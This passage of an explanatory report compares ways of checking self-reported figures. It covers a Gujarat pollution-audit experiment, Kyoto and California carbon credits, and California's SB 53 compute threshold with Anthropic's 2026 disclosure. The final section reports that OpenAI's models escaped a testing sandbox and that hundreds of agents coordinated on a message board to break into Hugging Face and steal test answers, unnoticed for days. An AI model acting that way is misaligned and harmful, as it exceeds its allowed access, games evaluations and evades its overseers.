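Audit prices suggest that the Board was right. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the experiment, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Some auditors reportedly sold reports for as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors must have reported readings they never took, which self-serving bias can't explain.

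### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system with four changes, and the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could neither shop around for a lenient one nor dismiss a strict one.
2. A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), whatever the report said. This was enough to cover a proper audit and leave a modest profit.
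3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. An auditor who made ten visits had an 89% chance that the engineers would check at least one of them.
4. In the second year only, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

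The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the auditor's reading of each pollutant with the engineers'. They divided the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary, to combine pollutants measured on different scales.

error = (auditor's reading − engineers' reading) ÷ standard deviation of engineers' readings

They then averaged the errors, giving water and air equal weight. A score of zero meant the auditor and the engineers agreed on average, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution.

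### What happened to the readings

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at some of the factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems. The figures for all pollutants in the table follow from the researchers' statistical estimates. "Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

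| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: within the limit, as auditors reported | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants: within the limit, as engineers measured | 56% | 62% |
| Dust in chimney smoke: just below the limit, as auditors reported | 73% | 39% |
| Dust in chimney smoke: just below the limit, as engineers measured | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the limit. They reported only 7% of factories as over the limit for dust, while the engineers found 59% over it. The false readings were usually just under the limit, presumably because they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

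The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them. Auditors still reported far more dust readings just below the limit than the engineers did.

Giles and Coglianese summarise this result as the randomly assigned auditors reporting emissions 50 to 70% higher, and Duflo and colleagues use a similar phrase in their introduction. But in the detailed results of Duflo and colleagues, 50 to 70% is the share of underreporting that the new system eliminated. Auditors under the old system reported pollution that was 0.30 standard deviations too low on average. The 50% estimate comes from comparing reports by the same firms, and it is too imprecise to rule out chance.

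In the second year, 15 auditing firms worked under both systems at once. Their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit under the new system. The firms were the same, so the difference can't have come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. In Gujarat, at least, the arrangement mattered more than who the auditors were, which the study of 95 carbon projects could only suggest.

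The factories also polluted less under the new system. When the researchers measured pollution about six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for some of the difference, and the estimate falls to 0.11 if the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings. They argue against doing so because those factories had long records of violations.

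The share of readings within the legal limits rose only from 57% to 60%, which may be chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because those slightly over the limit had little to fear from a truthful report. When the Board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off the power over 70% of the time, but it did so in under 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

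### Which change made the difference

The experiment shows that the four changes worked as a package, but not how much each contributed, because the same factories got all four. The sample was too small to test them separately.

The bonuses are a partial exception, because they started a year after the rest. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, probably because factories were cleaning up. It then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more truthful. But no group of factories had the first three changes without the bonuses in the second year, so something else that happened at the same time might explain the jump.

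There is weaker evidence that re-measurement had its own effect. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after the engineers had recently checked one of their factories. The auditors had not expected checks under that system, and Duflo and colleagues think they became more careful once they realised checks were possible. The researchers also doubt that the higher fee improved reporting simply by making auditors richer, because firms that worked under both systems had the extra money throughout but reported more truthfully only under the new one.

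The changes probably depend on one another. An auditor who was paid more but faced no risk of being checked could keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the factory. If factories still chose their auditors, those known to be lenient would keep getting work despite the checks. Random assignment on its own would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking the readings.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought about $7,300 in benefits from less pollution. They also warn that the effect might fade over a longer period, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

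### Could a carbon registry do the same?

In 2024, Renoster, a company that rates carbon credits, published a list of proposed reforms for Verra, including assigning auditors at random. Verra's *Building on Strengths, Addressing Challenges* rejects random assignment for two reasons. Accreditation rules require an auditor to confirm that it has the time and the right staff before it accepts a job, so Verra might have to ask several firms in turn. Verra also estimates that a firm without local staff might charge twice as much as one nearby.

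In Gujarat, the researchers dealt with the first difficulty by asking auditors to volunteer. More volunteered than they needed, and they gave each firm work in proportion to its number of teams. The second difficulty is more serious for Verra. All the factories in Gujarat were in two regions of one state, so a single fee could cover most audits, while Verra has projects in 125 countries. Verra could set a fee for each region and choose at random among firms with staff there, but some regions might have only one or two suitable firms.

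A registry that assigned auditors would also have to want strict ones. The Gujarat Board earned nothing from false readings, so it could support the experiment without losing income. Verra collects a fee on every credit the auditors approve, so if it chose them, it might reward leniency without intending to, as developers do now.

The carbon market has not moved far in this direction. From September 2025 to February 2026, the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which sets quality standards for credits, brought together auditors, registries, developers and outside experts to discuss audits. The resulting *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026) recommends clearer rules on fees, conflicts of interest and how often an auditor may work for the same client. It notes that some participants found other ways of paying auditors promising, but makes no formal recommendation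 about them. Gujarat's old system already limited repeat work, and its auditors still misreported. Carbon registries might enforce such rules better than the Board did, but auditors would still depend on developers for work.

### Why a baseline is harder to check than smoke

Re-measurement worked in Gujarat because the engineers could put their own instruments in the same chimney. A second team could similarly check a carbon project's actual emissions by measuring the remaining forest from satellite images, or by visiting homes to see whether people use the cookstoves.

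Even these checks require decent records. The reporter for Drilled found an Indian project that claimed to have distributed at least 700,000 LED bulbs. It listed about 20 interviews with users and gave their locations only as states, such as Uttar Pradesh. An inspector who wanted to re-measure a random 20% of the bulbs would not know where to find them.

The baseline is a bigger problem, because a second team can only redo the estimate, and its answer will depend on its method. Verra reviewed two academic studies that had re-estimated the effects of forest projects, including 12 Brazilian projects that appeared in both, and concluded that their results were largely different. Verra has an interest in casting doubt on such studies, but the disagreement would be a problem for a bonus scheme, because an honest auditor could lose money if the checker preferred another method. If the checker had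 to use the same lenient methodology as the auditor, both would reach the same inflated number and the auditor would earn a bonus for it.

One of the studies found that the projects it examined reduced deforestation by 47% over their first five years. Verra cites this in the projects' defence, but a project can reduce deforestation and still receive far too many credits, as Kariba did by Verra's own count.

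But a second team can test the forecast behind a baseline. Every year, researchers could pick projects at random and use satellite images to compare the forecast with actual forest loss in the reference area. Auditors could lose pay when forecasts they approved turned out far too high. At Kariba, such a check would have exposed the error years before the ten-year review. The choice of reference area would still be open to judgment, and auditors might refuse work in countries where deforestation is hard to predict.

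Under VM0048, Verra's new forest methodology, a project receives a share of a baseline calculated for the whole surrounding jurisdiction from the previous ten years of deforestation. The developer no longer makes its own forecast, so the auditor has fewer assumptions to assess. When Verra replied to Giles and Coglianese in July 2025, no project had completed registration under VM0048. A baseline based on past deforestation can still turn out too high, as Kariba's forecast did, if deforestation slows.

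Training compute is easier to check than smoke in one respect. Pollution changes from day to day, so an honest auditor's reading might differ from one the engineers took ten days later, whereas the logs of a training run cover the same event whenever someone reads them. But Gujarat's engineers took their own samples, while anyone re-checking a compute report would probably have to ask the developer for the logs.

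## Carbon schemes in which someone lost from inflated credits

Two government-run carbon schemes made someone bear the loss from false credits, an alternative to stricter audits for keeping reported figures accurate. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, the loss fell on the country where the project took place. In California, it usually falls on the company that uses the credit.

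### One allowance for each credit

The Kyoto Protocol gave each country with an emissions target a budget of one-tonne allowances for 2008–2012. A scheme called Joint Implementation let these countries approve projects at home and issue credits that companies and governments abroad could use. For every credit, the issuing country had to cancel one of its own allowances. By March 2015, countries had issued almost 872 million of these credits, about a third of all offset credits under the treaty.

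*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) explains the effect with an example. A country has 10,000 allowances and would emit 12,000 tonnes if it did nothing. It issues 1,000 credits, which leaves it with 9,000 allowances. If the projects really avoid 1,000 tonnes, its emissions fall to 11,000 tonnes and it still has 2,000 to cut, the same as before. If the projects avoid nothing, it has 3,000 tonnes to cut, so the country must cut an extra 1,000 tonnes or buy 1,000 allowances from elsewhere.

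Suppose instead that the country would emit only 5,000 tonnes. After issuing 1,000 false credits, it still has 9,000 allowances, far more than it needs, so it doesn't have to cut its emissions.

Russia and Ukraine had Kyoto Protocol targets well above their actual emissions, because the targets were based on emissions in 1990, before Soviet industry collapsed. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and its emissions were already 39% lower when it signed the treaty. Ukraine's emissions in the five years before 2008 were less than half its target.

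Countries had reason to keep surplus allowances if they could sell them or save them for later, but they accumulated about 13 billion and sold only about 450 million. The European Union's carbon market, then the largest in the world, accepted Joint Implementation credits but not national allowances. Shishlov, Bellassen and Leguet (2012) found in *Joint Implementation* that the credits sold for up to 50% more than the allowances. A country with a surplus could therefore turn an allowance that few people wanted into a credit that European companies would buy.

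Saving the surplus was also a poor option, because in December 2012 governments agreed on rules that made most of it unusable after that year. Until then, a country might have hoped to use it later, so a false credit may have meant a small loss even for Russia and Ukraine. Both countries issued credits much faster in 2012, when that hope was fading.

### Sixty projects and four countries

Kollmuss and colleagues drew a random sample of 60 projects, chosen to represent the whole scheme by region, project type and approval procedure. They read the project documents to assess whether each project would have gone ahead without income from credits. For example, they checked whether the developer had applied for credits before starting work or long after, and whether the project would have made money anyway.

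The developers' case was not plausible for 43% of the projects, which had received 73% of the sample's credits, and was questionable for another 12% of the credits. The researchers made these judgments from whatever documents were public. If three-quarters of the 872 million credits represented no real reductions, and 95% of those came from countries with a large surplus, about 620 million tonnes of false reductions went uncorrected. Kollmuss and colleagues put the figure at about 600 million.

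The largest group of projects removed coal from old waste heaps in Ukraine, on the grounds that the heaps might otherwise catch fire. These projects earned about a quarter of the scheme's credits. Almost all of them registered in 2012, at least four years after work had begun. Their figures implied that together they had produced around 30% of Ukraine's coal, which Kollmuss and colleagues consider highly unrealistic.

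To compare countries, the researchers instead rated the six largest project types, looked at some others more briefly, and then calculated how much of each country's total came from good or bad types.

| Country | Credits issued (millions) | Average emissions in 2003–2007 | Rating of the credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 503.3 | More than 50% below target | Serious concerns about more than 80% |
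| Russia | 266.2 | More than 20% below target | Serious concerns about more than 80% |
| Poland | 20.1 | About 24% below target | High quality for 70% |
| Germany | 13.6 | Above target | High quality for 97% |

The German and Polish ratings depend on very few projects. Eight projects at plants making nitric or adipic acid, which are used in fertiliser and nylon, earned 97% of Germany's credits. Four nitric acid projects earned 70% of Poland's.

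Germany behaved as one would expect of a country that lost from inflated credits. It approved 25 projects and rejected 45. Of the rejected projects, 44 would have captured methane from coal mines. These already received public subsidies for generating electricity from the gas, so the government doubted that they needed credits. One developer fought the decision up to the highest administrative court and lost. The operator of a nitric acid plant also sued and lost. It wanted a baseline of 4.5 kg of nitrous oxide (a powerful greenhouse gas) per tonne of acid, but the government had set 1.85–2.50 kg. The higher baseline would have required Germany to cancel more allowances.

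A government that loses from false credits is well placed to stop them. It sees the developer's documents and can refuse approval, so it is much more likely to succeed than an outsider who complains to a registry. Ukraine's government had the same power but had little to lose by approving weak claims. An official at the Ukrainian agency told the researchers that it "did not make a big issue of additionality". Poland published the least of the four countries, while Ukraine published most of its project documents in English and Ukrainian, which let outsiders see the weak claims.

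### What else could explain the difference

Poland is the main difficulty for this explanation, because it had a large surplus but issued few poor credits. One reason may be that its surplus was worth more than Ukraine's, since Poland, as an EU member, could probably use some of it after 2012.

EU law also ruled out many weak projects. Member states could give credits only for reductions beyond what EU law already required. If a project cut emissions at a factory or power station in the EU's carbon market, the government had to cancel an equal number of EU allowances. Ukraine had no such restriction, and energy-saving projects in industry and power supply earned 29% of its credits.

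The type of project matters too. A plant that destroys its nitrous oxide usually earns nothing from it except credits, so the credits probably caused the reduction. A project that recovers coal from a waste heap can sell the coal, so it might have gone ahead without credits. Ukraine had more coal heaps and Russia more oilfields, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of project available in each country. Project type can't explain all of it, though. Russian projects that destroyed industrial waste gases probably also depended on credits, but their claims rose well above the real reductions after safeguards against inflated baselines disappeared in 2011.

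Delays and personal interests may have made things worse. Russia approved no projects until 2010, and a developer that needed the income from credits was less able to wait than one whose project was profitable without it. In Ukraine, developers reported that they had to pass their credits through selected companies, which sometimes kept up to half. A tight cap might not have stopped this, because an official who favours such a company may not care what a cancelled allowance costs the country.

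Two other explanations are weaker. About 97% of the credits came through a procedure that let countries approve their own projects without international review. Germany and Poland used only this procedure, so it can't explain their better results. Results also varied by auditor. In the sample, 77% of the projects that Bureau Veritas approved made implausible claims, compared with 12% for other auditors. Some of that gap may reflect where Bureau Veritas worked, and developers chose and paid the auditors in any case.

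Nitric acid plants allow a fairer comparison, because the technology is similar everywhere. Western European governments other than Sweden's mostly set baselines of 1.85–2.5 kg of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid. Eastern European governments, which had surpluses, mostly used the plants' past emissions, and their baselines ranged from about 4.3 to 13.5 kg. A plant that cut its emissions to 1 kg per tonne would earn credits for 1.5 kg with a baseline of 2.5 kg, but for more than 7 kg with the 8.24 kg baseline set for one Romanian plant.

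This fits the idea that a tight cap makes governments stricter, but Sweden had no large surplus and still used high baselines. Some eastern countries also had extra time to comply with EU pollution limits, so a higher baseline may have been justified for a while. The low baselines may also have been inaccurate. Most western plants had been emitting more than the official baseline, and Kollmuss and colleagues think these plants probably received too few credits. A government that loses an allowance with every credit has a reason to under-credit as well as to prevent over-crediting.

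### California makes the buyer replace a bad credit

European companies that used Joint Implementation credits lost nothing if the reductions were false, because the EU still accepted the credits. The governments of buyer countries such as Switzerland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom also had to approve projects, but did not really assess them. Buyers in California's carbon market have more reason to care whether the reductions are real.

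California limits the emissions of large polluters. They must hand in an allowance for each tonne they emit, and they may use offset credits for a small part of the total. The state regulator, the Air Resources Board, issues these credits after an auditor and a private registry have checked the project. Under the California Air Resources Board's rules, it can later cancel a credit for any of three reasons:

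1. The project's report overstated its reductions by more than 5%.
2. The project broke an environmental or health and safety law that applied to it.
3. Another programme issued credits for the same reductions.

A company that has used a cancelled credit gets six months to replace it with a valid credit or an allowance. If the company has gone out of business, the project's operator must replace it. Suppose a project received 100,000 credits but achieved only 90,000 tonnes. The overstatement is about 11%, so 10,000 credits are invalid. A refinery that used 40,000 of the project's credits would have to replace 4,000. If the project had achieved 96,000 tonnes, the overstatement would be just over 4% and nobody would have to replace anything.

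The Board normally has eight years to cancel a credit, but only three if a different auditor approves the same report or, for many projects, a later one. Buyers prefer credits with a shorter period of risk, so developers have a reason to pay for a second audit. Traders began to price three-year and eight-year credits separately. They charged most for "golden" credits, which the seller promised to replace if the state cancelled them. Insurers also offered cover against cancellation.

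The voluntary market has nothing comparable. Cabiyo and Field note that buyers there generally have no remedy for over-crediting. They add that new insurance brokers have mostly covered the risk that a project fails to deliver its credits, and have offered little cover for poor-quality credits.

In January 2026 the Board proposed that nobody from the first audit team could work on the second audit. Otherwise a new auditing firm could hire the same people, and the second audit would not be independent. The Board also proposed to start the eight-year limit when it issues the credits. The limit currently starts at the end of the period in which the reductions took place. Forest projects can delay their audits for up to six years, so much of the limit may have passed before the credits exist.

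### Two days at an Arkansas incinerator

The Board first used its power to cancel credits in 2014, on credits from an incinerator in El Dorado, Arkansas, run by the waste company Clean Harbors. The plant destroyed old refrigerants and similar gases that damage the ozone layer and warm the climate. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2014), it accounted for 80% of the destruction of CFCs, one group of these gases, in the United States.

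In May 2014, after Clean Harbors settled a pollution case with the federal government, the Board began reviewing about 4.3 million credits from the plant. Forest Trends' *Offset Invalidation Rules Tested In California Cap-and-Trade* (2014) reported that trading in them stopped. Buyers clearly took the risk of cancellation seriously.

The case was about salty waste from the process, which the plant had not treated as hazardous. According to O'Brien and Kempf (2014), two lawyers who followed the case, the Board dated the violation from 2 February 2012, when the plant received a federal inspection report, to 3 February, when it changed its practice. In October 2014 the Board proposed to cancel 231,154 credits. Clean Harbors objected that the Board had made "significant errors of fact and law" and exceeded its authority.

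In November the Board cancelled 88,955 credits, about 2% of those under review. Evolution Markets' *ARB Makes Final Call on Offset Invalidations* (2014) reported that offset prices stayed within a narrow range during the investigation, though trading fell. Clean Harbors said it would stop burning these gases for California's offset projects (Mcgraw, *US: Clean Harbors set to exit California carbon market*, 2014).

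The review shows that the Board was willing to enforce its rules, but it offers little evidence on whether buyer liability makes carbon figures more accurate. The Board cancelled the credits because of the waste violation, not because they overstated how much gas the plant had destroyed. A careful buyer would have learned to check a project's environmental permits, a worthwhile step that would not have uncovered an inflated baseline.

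### Forest credits that followed the rules

Forest projects account for about 80% of California's offset credits, according to *California’s forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*. Many earn credits for holding more carbon than the average for forests in their region. The average serves as the baseline, on the assumption that the owner might otherwise log the forest until its carbon fell to that level.

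A region can contain very different forests. Suppose half of it is dry pine woodland holding 60 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre and half is wet forest holding 140, so the average is 100. An owner of ordinary wet forest can then claim 40 tonnes an acre without doing anything unusual, while an owner of ordinary pine woodland can claim nothing. Developers can choose where to set up projects, so they have an incentive to look for wet forest.

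In *Systematic over‐crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, Badgley, Freeman and Hamman (2022) tested whether this had happened. They collected the projects' records and used detailed forest survey data to compare each project with forests more like it. They estimated that the projects had received 30 million excess credits, about 29% of the credits they analysed. The 90% confidence interval is 20.5 to 38.6 million, and even the low end is about 230 times the number cancelled in the Arkansas case.

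The developers could get these credits without breaking any rule, because the regional averages were part of the Board's own protocol, the calculation rules for forest projects. When the Board investigates an overstatement, it may use the same protocol to work out the correct number, and a project that followed it would pass. Under the rules, a later change to a protocol is also not a reason to cancel credits issued under an earlier version. Even when a project did break the rules, buyers are not liable for forest credits issued up to 1 July 2014, because the forest owner has to replace them.

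A buyer therefore has good reason not to challenge a generous protocol. A refinery that uses 100,000 forest credits a year at $15 each might discover that the averages are too low and persuade the Board to correct them. Its old credits would remain valid, as they would have without the correction. New credits would become scarcer, and if the price rose to $17, the refinery would pay another $200,000 a year. The value of correcting the number, *L* in the earlier test, is negative for the refinery, so it would not challenge the protocol even if checking were free.

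Those who did challenge the rules had no credits at stake. In 2012 an environmental group, Citizens Climate Lobby, sued the Board over its use of offsets. The Climate Litigation Database records that a state court rejected the suit in January 2013 and that the Board's protocols survived because it had not acted arbitrarily in writing them. That standard is much easier to meet than accuracy, and a protocol can meet it and still give out too many credits.

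In its January 2026 proposal, the California Air Resources Board still defended the programme's calculation methods as "robust yet conservative", a general statement that does not answer the criticism of regional averages. The Board proposed no changes to the protocols then. A state law, SB 840, requires it to update all of them by January 2029 to reflect the best available science, and the Board said it was seeking more resources for the work. It also has a reason to avoid a sudden cut in the supply of offsets, which it describes as an important way to contain the cost of the state's climate policy.

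Cabiyo and Field suggest that a registry treat old credits as invalid if its newest methodology would not have produced them, and replace them from a reserve to which every project had contributed. Developers whose projects did well could get back some of the credits they had contributed. Someone would then lose from over-generous rules, but developers would find it harder to predict their income, and a registry that charges a fee for each credit might put off improving its methodology.

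A penalty for false compute reports could have the same weakness as California's liability rule. A developer would have a reason to follow the legal definition of training compute, but not to object if the definition left out part of the work.

### Rating agencies paid by buyers and investors

Agencies that rate carbon credits have existed only since 2020. Their customers include companies that want to avoid embarrassing purchases and investors who fund projects before the credits exist. An agency that gives a bad project a high rating may lose customers when the project's flaws become known. Developers pay auditors but not rating agencies, so an agency can give a low rating without losing the developer's business. Cabiyo and Field report that the agencies have found serious flaws in many types of project.

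Investors and rating agencies have a limited interest in accuracy. An investor that already owns credits would like them to be rated highly. A rating agency needs some projects to look good, because few people would pay for ratings if every credit were worthless.

It is hard for outsiders to tell how far the rating agencies agree, because the agencies use proprietary methods and often keep their ratings private, as Delacote and colleagues pointed out in June 2026. Sylvera and Ayrey agreed that the Kariba project was receiving too many credits, but Ayrey's estimate of the excess was far above Verra's later count. A buyer deciding whether to avoid a project may only need the agencies to agree that it is bad, but a regulator that wanted to correct the number of credits would also need them to agree on the size of the excess.

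Prices also suggest that the ratings have limited influence. Delacote and colleagues cite 2025 research in which the lowest-rated credits sometimes cost more than the highest-rated ones. Buyers do pay noticeably more for credits whose methodology has a quality label from the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market. That label is public, so buyers can cite it when defending a claim. However, it covers a whole methodology, and projects using the same methodology can differ widely.

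Some brokers now go beyond ratings and recalculate the number of credits. If a broker decides that 100,000 credits represent only 40,000 tonnes, it can sell them as 40,000. Cabiyo and Field call this "rightsizing" and think it works best for a large portfolio of unrelated projects, where errors can partly cancel out. Rightsizing can correct a miscalculated baseline but is poorly suited to judging whether a particular project would have happened anyway. The broker earns more if it settles on 60,000 tonnes instead of 40,000, and no independent auditor checks its calculation.

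## California's compute threshold and Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure

California's AI law has no equivalent of the Air Resources Board, which can cancel a carbon credit, and it leaves each developer to calculate its own training compute.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in 2026. It applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models (general-purpose models) trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has the heaviest duties.

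### What the law requires

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects its models from theft or tampering. According to the National Law Review, a single incident legally counts as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). According to the law firm Steptoe's guide, *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, the attorney general enforces penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

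The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the rule for counting compute. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that counted only pre-training would therefore break the rule. But the definition doesn't mention synthetic data, or the compute used to train a larger model whose answers a smaller one learned from.

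California doesn't routinely collect training compute totals. The department's page directs developers to two kinds of filing, one for critical safety incidents and one for summaries of the risks from using frontier models internally, and neither is a statement of training compute. A developer that puts its largest model's training compute at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations has nothing to file. The attorney general could presumably demand training records during an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect the developer.

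Outsiders are unlikely to supply that reason. According to the law firm Sidley's copy of the bill, the public can't use California's records law to obtain the incident reports or risk summaries. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the Office of Emergency Services must also leave trade secrets out of its own reports. Training compute would probably count as a trade secret, since most AI companies keep it confidential.

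Legislators knew the figure might be hard to check. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, considering whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators replaced this power with the department's yearly recommendations, so changing the threshold now takes a new law.

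New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank comparison, finds that all three states' laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to verify what they say. In California, at least, that power has not yet extended to routine checks of compute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, reports that they differ on key definitions and scope, so a company could be covered in one state and not in another.

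### What Anthropic disclosed

When SB 53 passed, commentators disagreed about how its compute threshold would work over time. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) expected that cheaper computing and heavy investment could push more models over the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that more efficient training could let capable and risky models stay under it. Fourteen months later, Anthropic disclosed that this had already happened.

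On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He also wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, used less than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

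Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same points that day in a statement covered by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that some of the models had used far less than 10²⁶ FLOPs and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. He concluded that regulators should also look at what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. The LessWrong user backslashN reports in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that McCandlish later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training.

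Anthropic did not name the models below the threshold or give a compute total for any of them. It published no logs or chip-hours from which an outsider could calculate one. It also did not explain how it treated cases the definition leaves unclear, such as a small model that learns from a large one.

The word "most" allows for some models above the threshold, and one is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. Its largest models may well qualify. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that Anthropic's Mythos used about 10²⁷ operations, based on the number of chips a leading company could use for three months. If that is even roughly right, Anthropic still has to publish a safety framework. But its smaller models are not legally frontier models, so duties tied to frontier models, including some incident reporting, do not apply to them.

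### An estimate that changed after the announcement

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI training on LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In a reply to backslashN, he revised several of the assumptions behind that guess. A common rule of thumb shows what the changes do to the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

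Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the active ones are those it uses for a given piece of text. Tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per active parameter that training takes for each token.

| Nesov's assumptions for Opus 4 | Before the disclosure | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
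| Precision of the arithmetic | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Operations, by the rule of thumb | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

The new total is about a quarter of the old one and falls below California's threshold, leaving room for up to 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations of later training. The chip figures give the same ratio, with half as many chips each doing about half as many operations per second at the higher precision.

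Nesov had based his original estimate partly on the price of using the models, along with guesses about Anthropic's profit margin and how efficiently its chips ran. Several combinations of model size, numerical precision and chip efficiency can explain the same price. When Anthropic announced a lower range, Nesov looked for a combination that fitted it. He could have done the same if the announcement had been false, so his revised estimate is no evidence that Anthropic counted correctly.

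Anthropic had made a similar disclosure in 2025, after Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, published an article. The company told him that its Sonnet 3.7 model would not be considered a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a correction by Mollick that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. In both cases, outsiders learned that a figure was too high because Anthropic chose to tell them.

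These overestimates did Anthropic little harm, which may explain why it took so long to correct them. California's threshold applies to the actual total, so a mistaken blog post doesn't put a model over it. McCandlish also acknowledged that disclosure would put Anthropic at some disadvantage to its competitors, but he said the issue had become important enough to justify that. The announcement did benefit the company in one way, by implying that it gets more out of its chips than its rivals do.

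### Who would lose from a false figure

An understated total is the more serious risk for the law. Suppose a developer's largest model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations and the developer privately concludes that it took 9 × 10²⁵. The table applies the three-part test to that error.

| Party | Loses from the error? | Can see it? | Can act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Only if someone finds out | Yes | Yes |
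| Customers | Very little | No | By asking for records in a contract |
| Rivals | A little, if they bear duties that the developer avoids | No | By complaining to the state |
| Investors | If a penalty or scandal follows | Perhaps, if they ask before investing | By refusing to invest |
| Outside estimators | No | Not this close to the line | By publishing an estimate |
| State of California | Yes | Not routinely | Through the attorney general |

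Only the developer can reliably see the error, and the developer gains from it, but the gain is limited. A company that already publishes a safety framework would save little by falling below the threshold, though a newcomer that would otherwise have to write one from scratch would save more.

The penalty may not be enough to deter that newcomer. If compliance would cost $2 million a year, as in the earlier hypothetical, and the attorney general had a one-in-five chance of discovering the omission, a single $1 million penalty would have an expected cost of $200,000. Expected penalties would exceed the saving only if there were more than ten such violations a year. A real company would also worry about damage to its reputation, which is harder to estimate.

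Unlike the buyers of Kariba's credits, a company that pays to use Claude has no reason to want a false figure. It wants good answers at a low price, and its bill doesn't depend on whether training took 9 × 10²⁵ operations or 1.1 × 10²⁶, so it also has almost no reason to check whether the reported figure is accurate.

A rival has a better motive, and an engineer who has changed jobs might even know roughly how much compute their former employer used. But a complaint could lead the state to ask every developer for its records, including the one that complained. Investors care about the cost of training and may learn something about it from a company's securities filings, but training runs just above and just below the threshold cost almost the same.

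Outside estimators have some stake in accuracy because they gain a reputation if they turn out to be right. But their estimates are too imprecise to detect what the developer in this example needs to hide, which is less than a fifth of its training. Nesov's two estimates differ by a factor of four.

That leaves the developer's own staff, who can see the logs and could expose the error, as insiders did at South Pole. Steptoe notes that SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose specific and substantial dangers to public health or safety. An engineer who discovers that a model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations might struggle to show that the miscount poses such a danger, especially if the model seems harmless.

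### Why the law did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a secure testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and tools. The models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 1,200 agents, each a copy of a model working on its own, found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites sources who told Reuters that OpenAI didn't notice the hack, which lasted for days.

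KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI did not have to tell California about any of this. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ compute threshold alone had left the incident outside the rules. State officials and independent lawyers point to a different part of the law.

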